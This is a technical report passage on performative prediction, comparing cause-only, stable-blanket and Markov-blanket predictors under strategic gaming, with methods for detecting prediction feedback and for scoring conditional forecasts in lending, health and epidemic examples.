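In practice, the four systems differ most in whether anyone measures the outcome in a way the prediction cannot affect. The CDC did so for flu, which is why outsiders could detect the errors within weeks and show how to reduce them. Surveys of victims or of drug use can provide such a measure for crime, but they are infrequent and rarely cover single neighbourhoods. Hospitals could have doctors review records without seeing the scores, although the orders in those records may be responses to alerts. Web pages have no agreed measure of usefulness.

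The cases also differ in who can run the decisive experiment. A hospital can withhold alerts at random, and a police force can send some patrols to randomly chosen areas, because each controls the response to its predictions. Google controlled the search suggestions that may have biased its flu model's estimates, but the outside researchers who diagnosed the problem did not.

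## Which effect features to leave out

Flu searches, antibiotic orders, recorded incidents and links can all change while the outcome stays the same. The simplest protection is to predict from causes alone. Whether that is worth the lost accuracy depends on which effects people can manipulate and whether the prediction also changes the outcome.

### The case for causes alone

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that predicts the chance of a claim from a car's colour and number of safety features, and prices the policy accordingly. Both features are correlated with claims, but only the safety features influence them, so adding safety features is improvement and picking another colour is gaming.

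If the insurer uses only causes of claims, drivers can lower their premium only by changing a cause. The relation between the causes and the outcome also stays the same, provided that people's changes are unrelated to the unrecorded influences on the outcome. In the chain X → Y → Z, the predictor Ŷ = X then keeps its error of 1. In models where the noise is not additive, the best predictor from X still stays the same, but its error can change because people may move to values of X at which the outcome is harder to predict.

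A model like this should also stay the same after retraining, since refitting it to the new data would give the same relation. Kulynych (2022) makes this argument in *Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability*, but the paper has two published abstracts that attribute the stability to different features. One attributes it to features that form a Markov blanket of the outcome, which include its effects, and the other attributes it only to features that directly affect the outcome. A feature such as temperature therefore qualifies under the first abstract but not the second.

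Kühne and colleagues' description of Kulynych's paper matches the Markov-blanket version. They say Kulynych adds the deployed model to the causal graph as a variable with arrows to the features but none to the outcome, then studies when the Markov-blanket predictor stays optimal on the data that result from deploying it.

The chain shows why the result needs conditions. Suppose that using the model raises Z by 1. The best prediction from X and Z changes from (X + Z)/2 to (X + Z − 1)/2, so refitting changes the model. If using the model changes only X, (X + Z)/2 remains the best predictor and refitting does not change it. A model that uses the Markov blanket is therefore stable if the response reaches the effects only through the outcome, while a model that uses only causes is stable even when people fake Z. Neither result applies when the prediction changes the outcome itself. In that case,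 retraining moves even the cause-only lender's weight on lost income from 1 towards 5.

### Zero error after people respond

A stable model may still be inaccurate, but Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that a classifier using only causes can reach zero error once people have responded to it.

The theorem assumes a graph in which some causal features and a hidden variable U determine a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower repays. U also influences the other features, which are called spurious. For instance, income may affect repayment, while education may only share a hidden cause with repayment, such as socioeconomic status. The spurious features are not effects of the outcome, so the theorem does not directly apply to features that are, such as symptoms or late-payment records.

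The theorem requires bounded ambiguity. A borrower's causal features are ambiguous if the borrower would repay for some values of U but not for others. Góis and colleagues assume that this ambiguity is bounded, meaning that a change of limited size in any ambiguous features is enough to make the borrower repay whatever the value of U.

This example, which is not from the paper, shows how this leads to zero error. Suppose a borrower repays if x + u is at least 0, where x is income on some scale and u is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Borrowers with x of at least 1 always repay, those with x below −1 never do, and the rest are ambiguous. The lender accepts everyone with x of at least 1. Raising x by one unit costs a borrower 1, and acceptance is worth δ.

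If δ is 2.5, everyone who starts between −1.5 and 1 raises x to 1 and then repays. Everyone below −1.5 leaves x unchanged, and the lender rightly rejects them. The classifier makes no errors, and the same holds for any larger δ, because the additional people who reach the bar also become able to repay. If δ is only 1, borrowers between −1 and 0 cannot reach the bar. The lender rejects all of them, although half would have repaid.

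The lender reaches zero error because borrowers change, not because it has learned more about them. At δ = 1, it would still gain from a feature that is caused by the outcome and that nobody could fake, since this could help it find the rejected borrowers who would have repaid.

Bounded ambiguity is a strong assumption. With normally distributed noise, as in the usual version of the chain, no value of X guarantees that Y is above 0, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem also assumes that people can raise the causal features enough to meet the bar, which may be unrealistic for income.

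Góis and colleagues' second theorem covers outcomes that remain partly random given the causal features and U. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the actual outcome. After people respond, a cause-only classifier fitted to old data has a bounded loss, while the loss of one that also uses spurious features has no bound. The bound, which equals the entropy of U plus the entropy of the outcome given the features, is loose. If U is a fair coin toss, its entropy alone is 0.69, the same as the loss from forecasting 50% for everyone.

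The main experiments simulated one causal feature and one spurious one. Using three datasets of 20,000 people, they searched for the linear classifier that made the fewest errors after people responded. As δ increased, the best classifier put less weight on the spurious feature and eventually gave it none. When people had a larger δ than the classifiers allowed for, the cause-only classifier remained optimal, while the one that used the spurious feature made errors. These simulations illustrate the theorem but don't test whether real populations meet its assumptions.

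As with the school that raised its threshold for books, some people who would have qualified anyway now have to spend more to be accepted. Góis and colleagues show that when an institution starts to anticipate how people will respond, those people are worse off on average in the short term. They can be better off in the long term if being wrongly accepted would have harmed them enough, as when a borrower gets a home loan and later loses the home.

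### The stable blanket

A cause-only model discards every effect, including those that nobody could fake. Kühne and colleagues study a predictor that discards fewer effects. In their game, an institution publishes a predictor, and a "follower" then changes some of the features. The institution knows which features the follower can change, but it doesn't need to know what the follower wants or how much effort the changes take.

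Their running example has five features. The labels in the second column were added here to adapt it to screening travellers for an infection, Y.

| Feature | Example | Place in the graph | Can the follower change it directly? | In the stable blanket? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Exposure to the virus | Cause of Y | Yes | Yes |
| X₂ | Age | Influences X₁ and X₄, among others | No | Yes |
| X₃ | Laboratory test | Effect of Y | No | Yes |
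| X₄ | Temperature | Effect of Y | Yes | No |
| X₅ | Nurse's triage grade | Downstream of X₄ | No | No |

To find the stable blanket, we first remove every effect of the outcome that the follower can manipulate, and everything downstream of them. The blanket is then the outcome's direct causes, its remaining direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

Exposure stays in the model even though travellers can change it, because the chance of infection then changes in line with the old relation. The triage grade is left out because the nurse bases it partly on temperature, even though travellers cannot change the grade directly. Age belongs in the blanket if it influences infection or the test result. If it influenced only temperature, it would be left out too, since it would only help interpret a temperature reading that the model doesn't use.

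Given the stable blanket, the distribution of the outcome is the same whatever the follower does. To see what this is worth, add a second effect to the chain, W = Y + U_W, where U_W is independent noise with variance 1. Nobody can fake W, but everyone can raise Z by an amount g that the institution doesn't correct for. Direct calculation gives these mean squared errors:

| Features | Predictor | g = 0 | g = 1 | g = 3 |
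|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (causes only) | X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and W (stable blanket) | (X + W)/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X, W and Z (Markov blanket) | (X + W + Z)/3 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The stable blanket has half the error of the cause-only model and is equally immune to gaming. Adding Z helps only when g is below about 1.2.

Kühne and colleagues prove that this ordering is general. Whatever the follower does, the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest expected loss among all predictors that avoid the manipulable effects and their descendants, which include the cause-only predictor. But this does not yet settle the game, because the follower might respond to one predictor more harmfully than to the other. They prove that the stable blanket still does at least as well as the causes for two kinds of follower:

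- One wants to make the institution's error as large as possible.
- The other wants a higher (or lower) average prediction, minus the cost of changing the features.

In the second case, the relation between features and outcome stays fixed for both predictors, so each predictor's average prediction always equals the average outcome. A given action therefore earns the follower the same reward under either predictor, and the follower acts the same way under both. This also means followers can raise the average prediction only by raising the average outcome.

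The order can reverse with other aims. In Kühne and colleagues' example, the follower sets a cause X₁ to 0 or 1 to minimize the average squared prediction. The outcome occurs with probability 1/2 if X₁ = 0 and 1/3 if X₁ = 1. An effect X₂ equals the outcome when X₁ = 1 and is always 0 when X₁ = 0.

The cause-only model predicts 1/2 when X₁ = 0 and 1/3 when X₁ = 1, so the follower chooses X₁ = 1 and the expected squared error is 2/9. With the stable blanket, the predictions at X₁ = 1 would match the outcome exactly. Their average square would be 1/3, so the follower chooses X₁ = 0, where the average square is 1/4. X₂ contains no information about the outcome when X₁ = 0, and the expected squared error is 1/4. The stable blanket does worse because it gives the follower a reason to avoid the situation in which the effect would have helped. Keeping the average squared prediction small is an unusual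 aim for a follower, but the example shows that the theorem cannot cover every aim.

### Removing too much

The stable blanket can also discard useful features. In another of Kühne and colleagues' examples, one effect exactly copies a yes-or-no outcome unless the follower manipulates a second effect. That manipulation makes the copy wrong with probability p. The copy is downstream of the manipulable effect, so the stable blanket excludes both and is empty. The institution can then only forecast 50% for everyone, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If p is 0.1, a predictor that uses the excluded features has an error of at most 0.09 whatever the follower does.

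A feature downstream of something manipulable can still be useful. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket has the best worst-case performance under conditions that roughly require the follower to be able to make the excluded features useless. If manipulation is weak, giving a feature a smaller weight may be better than leaving it out, as Björkegren and colleagues found with phone data.

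This choice arises in US credit scoring. An authorised user can spend on someone else's credit card without being liable for the charges, and scoring models have traditionally treated the account's history as the user's own. Some companies charge people $1,000 to $2,000 to add them to a stranger's well-maintained account, which raises their score without changing how they repay. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account would move 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit category.

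FICO, a developer of credit scores, announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore these accounts. It reduced their weight instead, after warnings that ignoring them might break a rule that requires lenders to consider accounts shared by spouses. According to the same research, excluding the accounts made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy, but significantly reduced accuracy for people with two or fewer accounts of their own, the people lenders knew least about.

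### Tests in simulation and in a light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues simulated their five-feature graph with linear and nonlinear equations. The follower was a neural network trained either to maximize the institution's error or to lower its predictions. The model with all five features did well when the follower could make only small changes, but its error rose sharply as the permitted changes grew. The model using the stable blanket had a lower error throughout than the model using only the causes, because it also used X₃, the effect that the follower could not change.

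The errors of both restricted models stayed constant in the linear case but rose somewhat in the nonlinear case, partly because the follower pushed the features into regions where the fitted models were inaccurate. More training data reduced this problem. Removing manipulable effects therefore protects a perfectly fitted model better than one fitted to limited data.

A second experiment used real measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a controllable light source and infrared and visible-light sensors at three positions. The outcome was a yes-or-no variable constructed from the first infrared sensor. The follower tried to lower the average prediction by choosing among up to 49 interventions on the two sensors at the third position. It could lower the average much only when the model used every feature, and that model had the largest error under the widest choice of interventions.

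The researchers first drew a causal graph from the device's partial documentation. It implied that the stable blanket was the light-source setting alone, but statistical tests contradicted the graph, possibly because background light affected all the sensors. If so, the stable blanket also includes the two sensors at the second position. A method that used no graph selected exactly this larger set by searching for feature sets whose relation to the outcome was the same in three training environments. It had the lowest error of the models tested, except when the follower had very little choice.

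This is evidence for keeping predictive features that the follower cannot manipulate, but those features, the sensors at the second position, were not effects of the outcome. In the corrected graph, they share causes with the outcome. The follower was also an algorithm that could try out each intervention before choosing, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

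Kühne and colleagues assume that the follower cannot intervene on the outcome directly and that the causal graph has no cycle. The first assumption fails under outcome performativity, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study. Both assumptions fail when a lender's interest rates affect strain and the next late-payment record.

The guarantee can fail in that loop. Suppose nobody can fake Z, so that the stable blanket is X and Z and its predictor is (X + Z)/2. Let each unit of predicted strain add α units of real strain, as before. If the lender does not refit either model and outcomes settle, a direct calculation for the chain gives these errors:

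| α | Error with X and Z | Error with X alone |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.62 | 1.64 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 3.88 | 2.44 |

When α exceeds 1, the model that is preferable under Kühne and colleagues' theorem has the larger error, even though nobody has manipulated anything. The outcomes still settle at α = 1.2, because the loop gain is only 0.6. At α = 0.8, using Z lowers the error but doubles the variance of borrowers' strain. When the response damps the outcome, using Z reduces both the error and the variance. A designer therefore has to consider both whether people can fake the feature and how the institution's own response affects the outcome.

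*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) extends the stable blanket to graphs with cycles. Its basic unit is a group of variables that all influence one another, rather than a single variable. The blanket includes every observed variable in the outcome's group, because σ-separation, the independence rule for cyclic graphs, can never separate such a variable from the outcome.

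For cyclic graphs, Xiang's setting excludes interventions on any variable in the outcome's group. This suits a market in which price and supply influence each other and the interventions affect something else, but not the lender's loop, where strain, the late-payment record and the prediction all belong to one group. Deploying a new model is an intervention inside that group because it replaces the equation for the prediction. Hiding a late payment is also an intervention inside the group.

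### What the missing features cost

Leaving out an informative effect causes a loss that more data cannot repair. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary for Tabular Prediction* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) compares this loss with the harm from including useless features. The Markov boundary is the smallest Markov blanket, called "the blanket" in this report.

In a linear model with normally distributed noise, each useless feature adds about σ²/n to the mean squared error, where σ² is the variance of the remaining noise and n is the number of training examples. In the chain, σ² is 1/2 when the model uses X and Z, so with 1,000 examples, one useless feature adds about 0.0005. Dropping Z adds 0.5, an increase that does not shrink as n grows.

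Wan and colleagues tested six prediction methods on 3,450 simulated tasks, each with 1,000 examples and between 40 and 1,000 features. Using only the features in the true boundary reduced median error by 35% for ridge regression, which otherwise keeps every feature, but by only 2% for LASSO, which already discards many. These gains came from removing useless features while keeping all the informative ones, including effects. They therefore don't support a cause-only model, which also removes informative features.

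An analyst has to estimate the boundary, which worked poorly when Wan and colleagues tested this. Two of the three estimation methods they tried could handle 200 features, and the third failed at 100. The estimates often missed features that belonged in the boundary. With TabPFN, a model pretrained on simulated tables, no estimated boundary beat the full set of features in more than 40% of the tasks at any size. An institution that wants a stable blanket has the same problem, and also has to know which effects people can manipulate.

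The simulated tasks kept the same causal graph in training and testing, and nobody responded to the predictions. The results therefore show how much worse predictions get when a model omits features, but not how much the omission protects against changes in the graph or people's responses to predictions.

Testing models in new hospitals or regions doesn't fill this gap. If exposure to a virus varies more in a new region, the predictor (X + Z)/2 still has half the error of X alone. Even if the region's thermometers have twice the noise variance, the predictor's error rises only from 0.5 to 0.75. A comparison across such regions would favour the model that uses the effect, which is the right choice for regions that differ only in these ways.

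If travellers instead raise Z by g to get a higher prediction, the error of (X + Z)/2 becomes 0.5 + g²/4, which exceeds 1 once g is above about 1.4. Unlike an ordinary shift, a strategic response depends on which model is used, because people have a reason to change Z only if the model uses it, and a stronger reason the more weight it gives Z. Old data from other regions contain no response to the model, because nobody had deployed it there yet.

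The same problem affects methods that search for stable features without a causal graph. Before anyone screens travellers, the relation between infection and temperature may be the same at every airport, so a statistical test would classify temperature as stable. That relation would change once travellers learned of the screening and started taking fever-reducing drugs. Kühne and colleagues acknowledge that features that are stable across the training environments may not remain stable when followers respond to the deployed rule. The institution has to learn how followers will respond from another source, such as a trial in which it publishes the rule to some people and measures how they change their behaviour.

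## Detecting the feedback and predicting in spite of it

An institution that keeps an effect feature because it predicts too well to drop needs to know how strongly its own predictions affect the feature's next reading. Ordinary records do not show this. A borrower's predicted strain will be similar in March and April whether or not the first prediction affected the second, because the same income and habits affect both predictions.

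### Adding noise to live predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes a small experiment to detect feedback. Its example is a search engine that estimates whether a page is news, partly from how often people click on it. If the search engine features pages with high scores, they get more clicks and their scores rise again, although the pages are no more newsworthy. In a large company, where many models feed into one another, engineers may not know all the routes this feedback can take. They may also be unable to switch the model off, because other software relies on it.

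The experiment adds a random number ν to each prediction before anyone acts on it. If later predictions depend on ν, there must be feedback, since nothing else connects them. In the lending loop it works like this:

1. The model predicts Ŷ, and the lender sets the interest rate as if the prediction were Ŷ + ν.
2. The noise changes the borrower's strain by αν, and so changes the late-payment record by αν.
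3. The next prediction changes by αbν.
4. The analyst regresses the next predictions on the noise. The slope estimates αb, which is the loop gain.

With n people, the standard error of the slope is the square root of Var(next prediction) / (n × Var(ν)). Adding more noise therefore achieves the same standard error with fewer people, but it disturbs their interest rates more. The analyst can also reduce the error by first subtracting the part of the next prediction that the old prediction explains.

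Suppose the loop gain is 0.4, X persists, and U_Y and U_Z take new values every month. By direct calculation, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1, the analyst needs about 34,000 borrowers to get a standard error of 0.1, or about 6,800 after making the subtraction. The noise changes the typical borrower's strain by 0.08.

The slope does not show whether the loop is an outcome loop or a measurement loop, because both can have the same gain. A lender that later observes the strain itself can estimate α by regressing the strain on the noise. The experiment also detects only responses to a person's own prediction, so the slope is 0 if everyone games a published rule to the same extent whatever their score.

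Feedback can be nonlinear. For example, a search engine may feature only pages that score above a threshold. Wager and colleagues therefore model the next prediction as what it would have been without feedback plus f(ŷ + ν), where ŷ is the old prediction, ŷ + ν is the published prediction, and f can be any function. For each page, the analyst subtracts the average next prediction among pages with the same ŷ. The result is f(ŷ + ν) minus the average of f near ŷ, plus unrelated variation. Each page provides a little information about how f changes over a short distance, and the analyst fits one curve to all these differences. The differences do not determine the overall level of f, so Wager and colleagues set its average to 0.

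The researchers tried this method on a classifier that a search engine was about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. The pilot left live predictions unchanged and used about 100,000 records from historical logs, half to fit the classifier and half to simulate feedback over five periods. The simulation used about six artificial rules, each of which raised a feature at random if the feature was already high and the last prediction was positive. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the log-odds scale, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the prediction. However, the researchers had specified where to expect a jump. The pilot is evidence that the method can find feedback of a realistic size, but because the feedback was simulated, it is not evidence that the search engine's own predictions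 caused feedback.

### Why recording the predictions is not enough

Many institutions would rather learn from the data they already have. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' α² result shows why those data must include the predictions. Without them, an analyst cannot account for a change of model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose fitting the outcome to both the features and the recorded prediction, which they call "predicting from predictions". The fitted equation should then forecast outcomes under a new model.

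But a model normally gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, so the data cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features. Suppose a lender uses Ŷ = X, and strain is Y = X + 0.8Ŷ + U_Y. In the data, Y is 1.8X plus noise, and many equations fit equally well. They disagree once the lender switches to Ŷ = 0.5X:

| Fitted equation | Average strain under the old model | Forecast under the new model |
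|---|---|---|
| X + 0.8Ŷ (true) | 1.8X | 1.4X |
| 1.8X | 1.8X | 1.8X |
| 1.8Ŷ | 1.8X | 0.9X |

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that no amount of such data identifies the true equation without further assumptions, and they give three conditions under which the data do identify it.

The simplest is randomness in the predictions. Some institutions already add noise to protect privacy, so people with the same features receive different predictions. The data support conclusions only about predictions the old model could have made for those people, so if the noise is small, the new model's predictions must stay close to the old model's.

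Another condition is that the model is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. If Ŷ = X + 0.1X² and the direct effect of X is known to be linear, any curvature in the outcome must come from the prediction. The outcome X + 0.8Ŷ contains 0.08X², and dividing 0.08 by 0.1 gives the correct α = 0.8. But if the direct effect is also curved, the analyst will wrongly attribute that curvature to the prediction. The method also assumes that the effects of the features and the prediction add together.

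The data are also enough to measure the prediction's effect if predictions take only a few values, such as "approve" and "reject", while the features vary continuously. The effect is then the sudden change in outcomes at the cut-off. To extend the result to people far from the cut-off, the analyst must again assume that the effects add. The comparison can also fail if applicants just below the cut-off fake a feature to get over it, because the applicants just above and just below it are then no longer alike.

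Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on census data about the incomes of roughly 195,000 Californians, with simulated effects of the predictions on income. They collected data under one model and tested the fitted equation under a second, which they had trained on shuffled incomes so that its predictions would differ greatly. When the first model was linear and deterministic, the fitted equation attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, as in the last row of the table, and did worse than an equation that ignored the predictions. Adding noise, adding squared features or rounding the predictions each fixed this, and the error then matched that of an equation fitted to data collected under the second model.

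Even a little noise was enough in a dataset this large. But with 5,000 examples, the error became larger and more variable the more the new model differed from the old one, so the researchers advise changing a deployed model in small steps. They chose simulated responses that met their conditions, so the tests don't show how often real responses meet them.

Randomisation is the most reliable of the three conditions, but a lender that randomised its predictions would also randomise interest rates. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that regulation currently prevents this. A lender can still use the other two conditions, but they rely on assumptions about the shape of the response that it may be unable to test with its own data.

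### What an effect feature breaks

All three results assume that nothing unrecorded influences both the prediction and the outcome. The proof needs this assumption to equate, for any fixed X, the average outcome among people who received a prediction ŷ with the average that would result if everyone with that X received ŷ. If the model uses an effect feature, the outcome influences the prediction, and this step of the proof fails.

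In the chain, the regression can make the prediction appear to cause all of the strain when it causes none. Suppose predictions have no effect on strain (α = 0), the lender uses Ŷ = (X + Z)/2, and the analyst records X and Ŷ but not Z. Borrowers with the same X now receive different predictions, so the regression has a unique solution, Y = Ŷ, with no weight on X. Ŷ gets all the weight because it contains information about U_Y, which the analyst did not record.

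Adding Z to the regression helps only if the reading comes from before the prediction, because a later reading already contains part of the prediction's effect. If the lender adds random noise to its predictions and the analyst uses a later reading, the fitted equation is (X + Z + αŶ)/2, which halves the estimated effect. With the reading that the model used, Ŷ gets the correct weight, α. Both results come from direct calculation, assuming that U_Y and U_Z persist from one review to the next. A lender that keeps an effect feature needs to store each reading with its date and the prediction it led to, or it loses the information it needs to correct the estimate. Regressing the outcome on the added noise alone avoids the problem, because the borrower's strain cannot influence a random number.

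### Random predictions before deployment

An institution can also test for feedback before it has a model. *Actions Have Consequences* proposes assigning each person a prediction of "yes" or "no" by coin toss, acting on the predictions as usual and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. A significant difference means that predictions affect outcomes. Effect features cannot distort the comparison, because the coin alone determines the prediction.

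The difficulty is the number of people needed. If the outcome occurs with probability p₀ after a "no" and p₁ after a "yes", the paper estimates the minimum size of each group as

N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²)

where s = p₀ + p₁ and d = p₀ − p₁. If the prediction raises the rate of default from 10% to 15%, this is about 340 people per group. If it raises the rate only to 11%, it is about 7,200. Even these figures are optimistic. At the size the formula gives, a standard test would detect a real effect only about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many people.

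The paper's only test on real responses used data from a Japanese fashion website, ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. The test treated an item's position as the prediction, although it is not one in the usual sense, and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but there was no sign of an effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000, which shows that a test can easily miss weak feedback.

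A null result is also ambiguous because the test compares averages, so a warning that helps some pupils and discourages others may appear to have no effect. Results can take years to arrive when the outcome is graduation or the repayment of a long loan. The method also requires acting on predictions that are no better than chance, which a hospital could not do when deciding which patients to treat as dying. Slightly perturbing a good model's output is much less intrusive.

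### Estimating what would happen without the system

Sometimes the institution already knows that its predictions change the outcome, because they are meant to. A hospital alarm should lead to treatment that prevents the event it warns of. Refitting the alarm to the resulting data can therefore weaken it, as happened to the blood-pressure model.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, argue that such a system should predict what the risk would be if nobody saw its predictions, which they call the baseline predictor. They prove that outcomes recorded while the system is in use do not identify this predictor on their own, but can if the hospital also records what happens between the prediction and the outcome, most naturally the treatment.

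For example, take patients with the same features, of whom 10% deteriorate with treatment and 50% without it. Once doctors see the alarm, they treat 90% of these patients, and 14% deteriorate. To find the baseline, the hospital asks doctors to write down the treatment they intend before it shows them the score. If they would have treated only 30%, the baseline risk is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50% = 38%

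A model refitted in the ordinary way would predict 14%, which might be too low to trigger the alarm.

In a simulation by Boeken and colleagues, an alarm reduced the frequency of a bad outcome from about 50% to about 3%. Before each change of model, their method estimated the change's effect on outcomes from the treatments it would lead to. The method correctly estimated that introducing the alarm would lower the frequency by 47 percentage points and that replacing the alarm with a naively refitted version would raise the frequency by the same amount. The simulation met all the method's assumptions.

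Those assumptions are hard to meet in a real hospital. The stated intentions must match what doctors would really do. Each treatment doctors would choose without the score must also occur among similar patients whose doctors have the score. And the hospital must record anything else that influences both the treatment and the outcome, such as how ill the patient looks to the doctor. The method assumes, too, that the system does not alter the features. In a causal cycle, earlier predictions have already affected today's reading, so the method estimates the risk if doctors ignore the score from now on, not the risk if the hospital had never installed the system.

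A randomised trial of the alarm needs fewer assumptions, but a hospital may consider withholding warnings unethical. A review cited by Boeken and colleagues found hardly any post-deployment evaluations of the medical AI devices that US regulators approved between 2015 and 2020.

### A forecast for each action

Estimating a baseline separates the outcome from the response to the prediction. A forecaster can also separate them by predicting the outcome under each action that might follow the forecast. In the Covid-19 example, where a high forecast triggers distancing, no single forecast comes true. Boeken and colleagues instead make two forecasts, that a wave is certain without distancing and that it will not happen with distancing. Policy makers then choose distancing and there is no wave, which matches the second forecast. The first forecast is still correct about what would have happened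 without distancing.

This works if the forecast influences the outcome only through the action, and nothing unrecorded influences both the action and the outcome. In graphical terms, the action d-separates the forecast from the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary if the forecaster knows only the causal graph. Without it, some model with the same graph has no correct forecast. The condition would fail if a frightening forecast led people to stay at home whatever the government decided. The forecaster could add staying at home to the list of actions, but the list may become long, and the theory covers only actions that can be listed.

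A lender could similarly forecast a borrower's strain at each interest rate, which would avoid the error that moved the cause-only model's weight on X from 1 to 5. But it has to learn these forecasts from data, and if each borrower's rate is an exact function of the model's inputs, the data again cannot separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the inputs. Boeken and colleagues prove that a single refit gives a correct and stable forecast if every action remains possible whatever the forecast. A lender that isn't allowed to vary its rates cannot meet that condition.

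Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem more easily by predicting a shorter time ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid-19 in Germany and Poland that used only short horizons, which would leave new policies little time to change the numbers.

### Scoring conditional forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues found that proper scoring rules can give a forecaster an incentive to misreport, and this incentive remains when the forecaster is asked to predict the outcome of each action separately. Suppose an event that the decision maker wants has a probability of 0.5 under action A and 0.25 under action B, and the decision maker picks the action with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the decision maker chooses A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the decision maker chooses B,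 and the false forecast for A is never tested. The forecast for B is correct, and its expected squared error is only 0.19.

Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Even when the action separates the forecast from the outcome, the only ordinary scoring rules that make a correct forecast the best choice, however forecasts lead to actions, are trivial ones that ignore the forecast. They offer two remedies.

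One remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker. In the example, the honest report is worth 0.5 on average and the false one 0.25. This payment alone would not penalise a forecast of 0.9 for A, which leads to the same choice, so the decision maker adds a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, or the forecaster could again earn more by steering the decision maker towards the more predictable one. The decision maker therefore needs to know a lower limit on that difference, and must always choose the action that looks best according to the forecast. The forecaster also bears the risk of bad luck.

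The other remedy is to score only how wrong the forecast was, without penalising it for the outcome's own unpredictability. For one action, if the event happened in a fraction p̂ of n cases and the forecast was f, the penalty is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation in p̂, so on average the penalty equals the squared error in the forecast probability. Boeken and colleagues show that this works with as few as two cases per action, though a penalty based on so few will vary widely. The method suits a lender with thousands of similar loans better than a government facing one epidemic.

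In the two-action example, this penalty averages 0 for both the honest report and the false one. The forecaster no longer gains by misreporting A, but also loses nothing by it, because the decision maker still never tries A. Honesty is strictly better only if every action has some chance of being chosen whatever the forecast. An older proposal, which divides each score by the probability of the action taken so that rare actions count for more, has the same requirement. Under either method, the decision maker must sometimes choose the apparently worse action, which may be acceptable for traffic routes but not for surgery or epidemic control.
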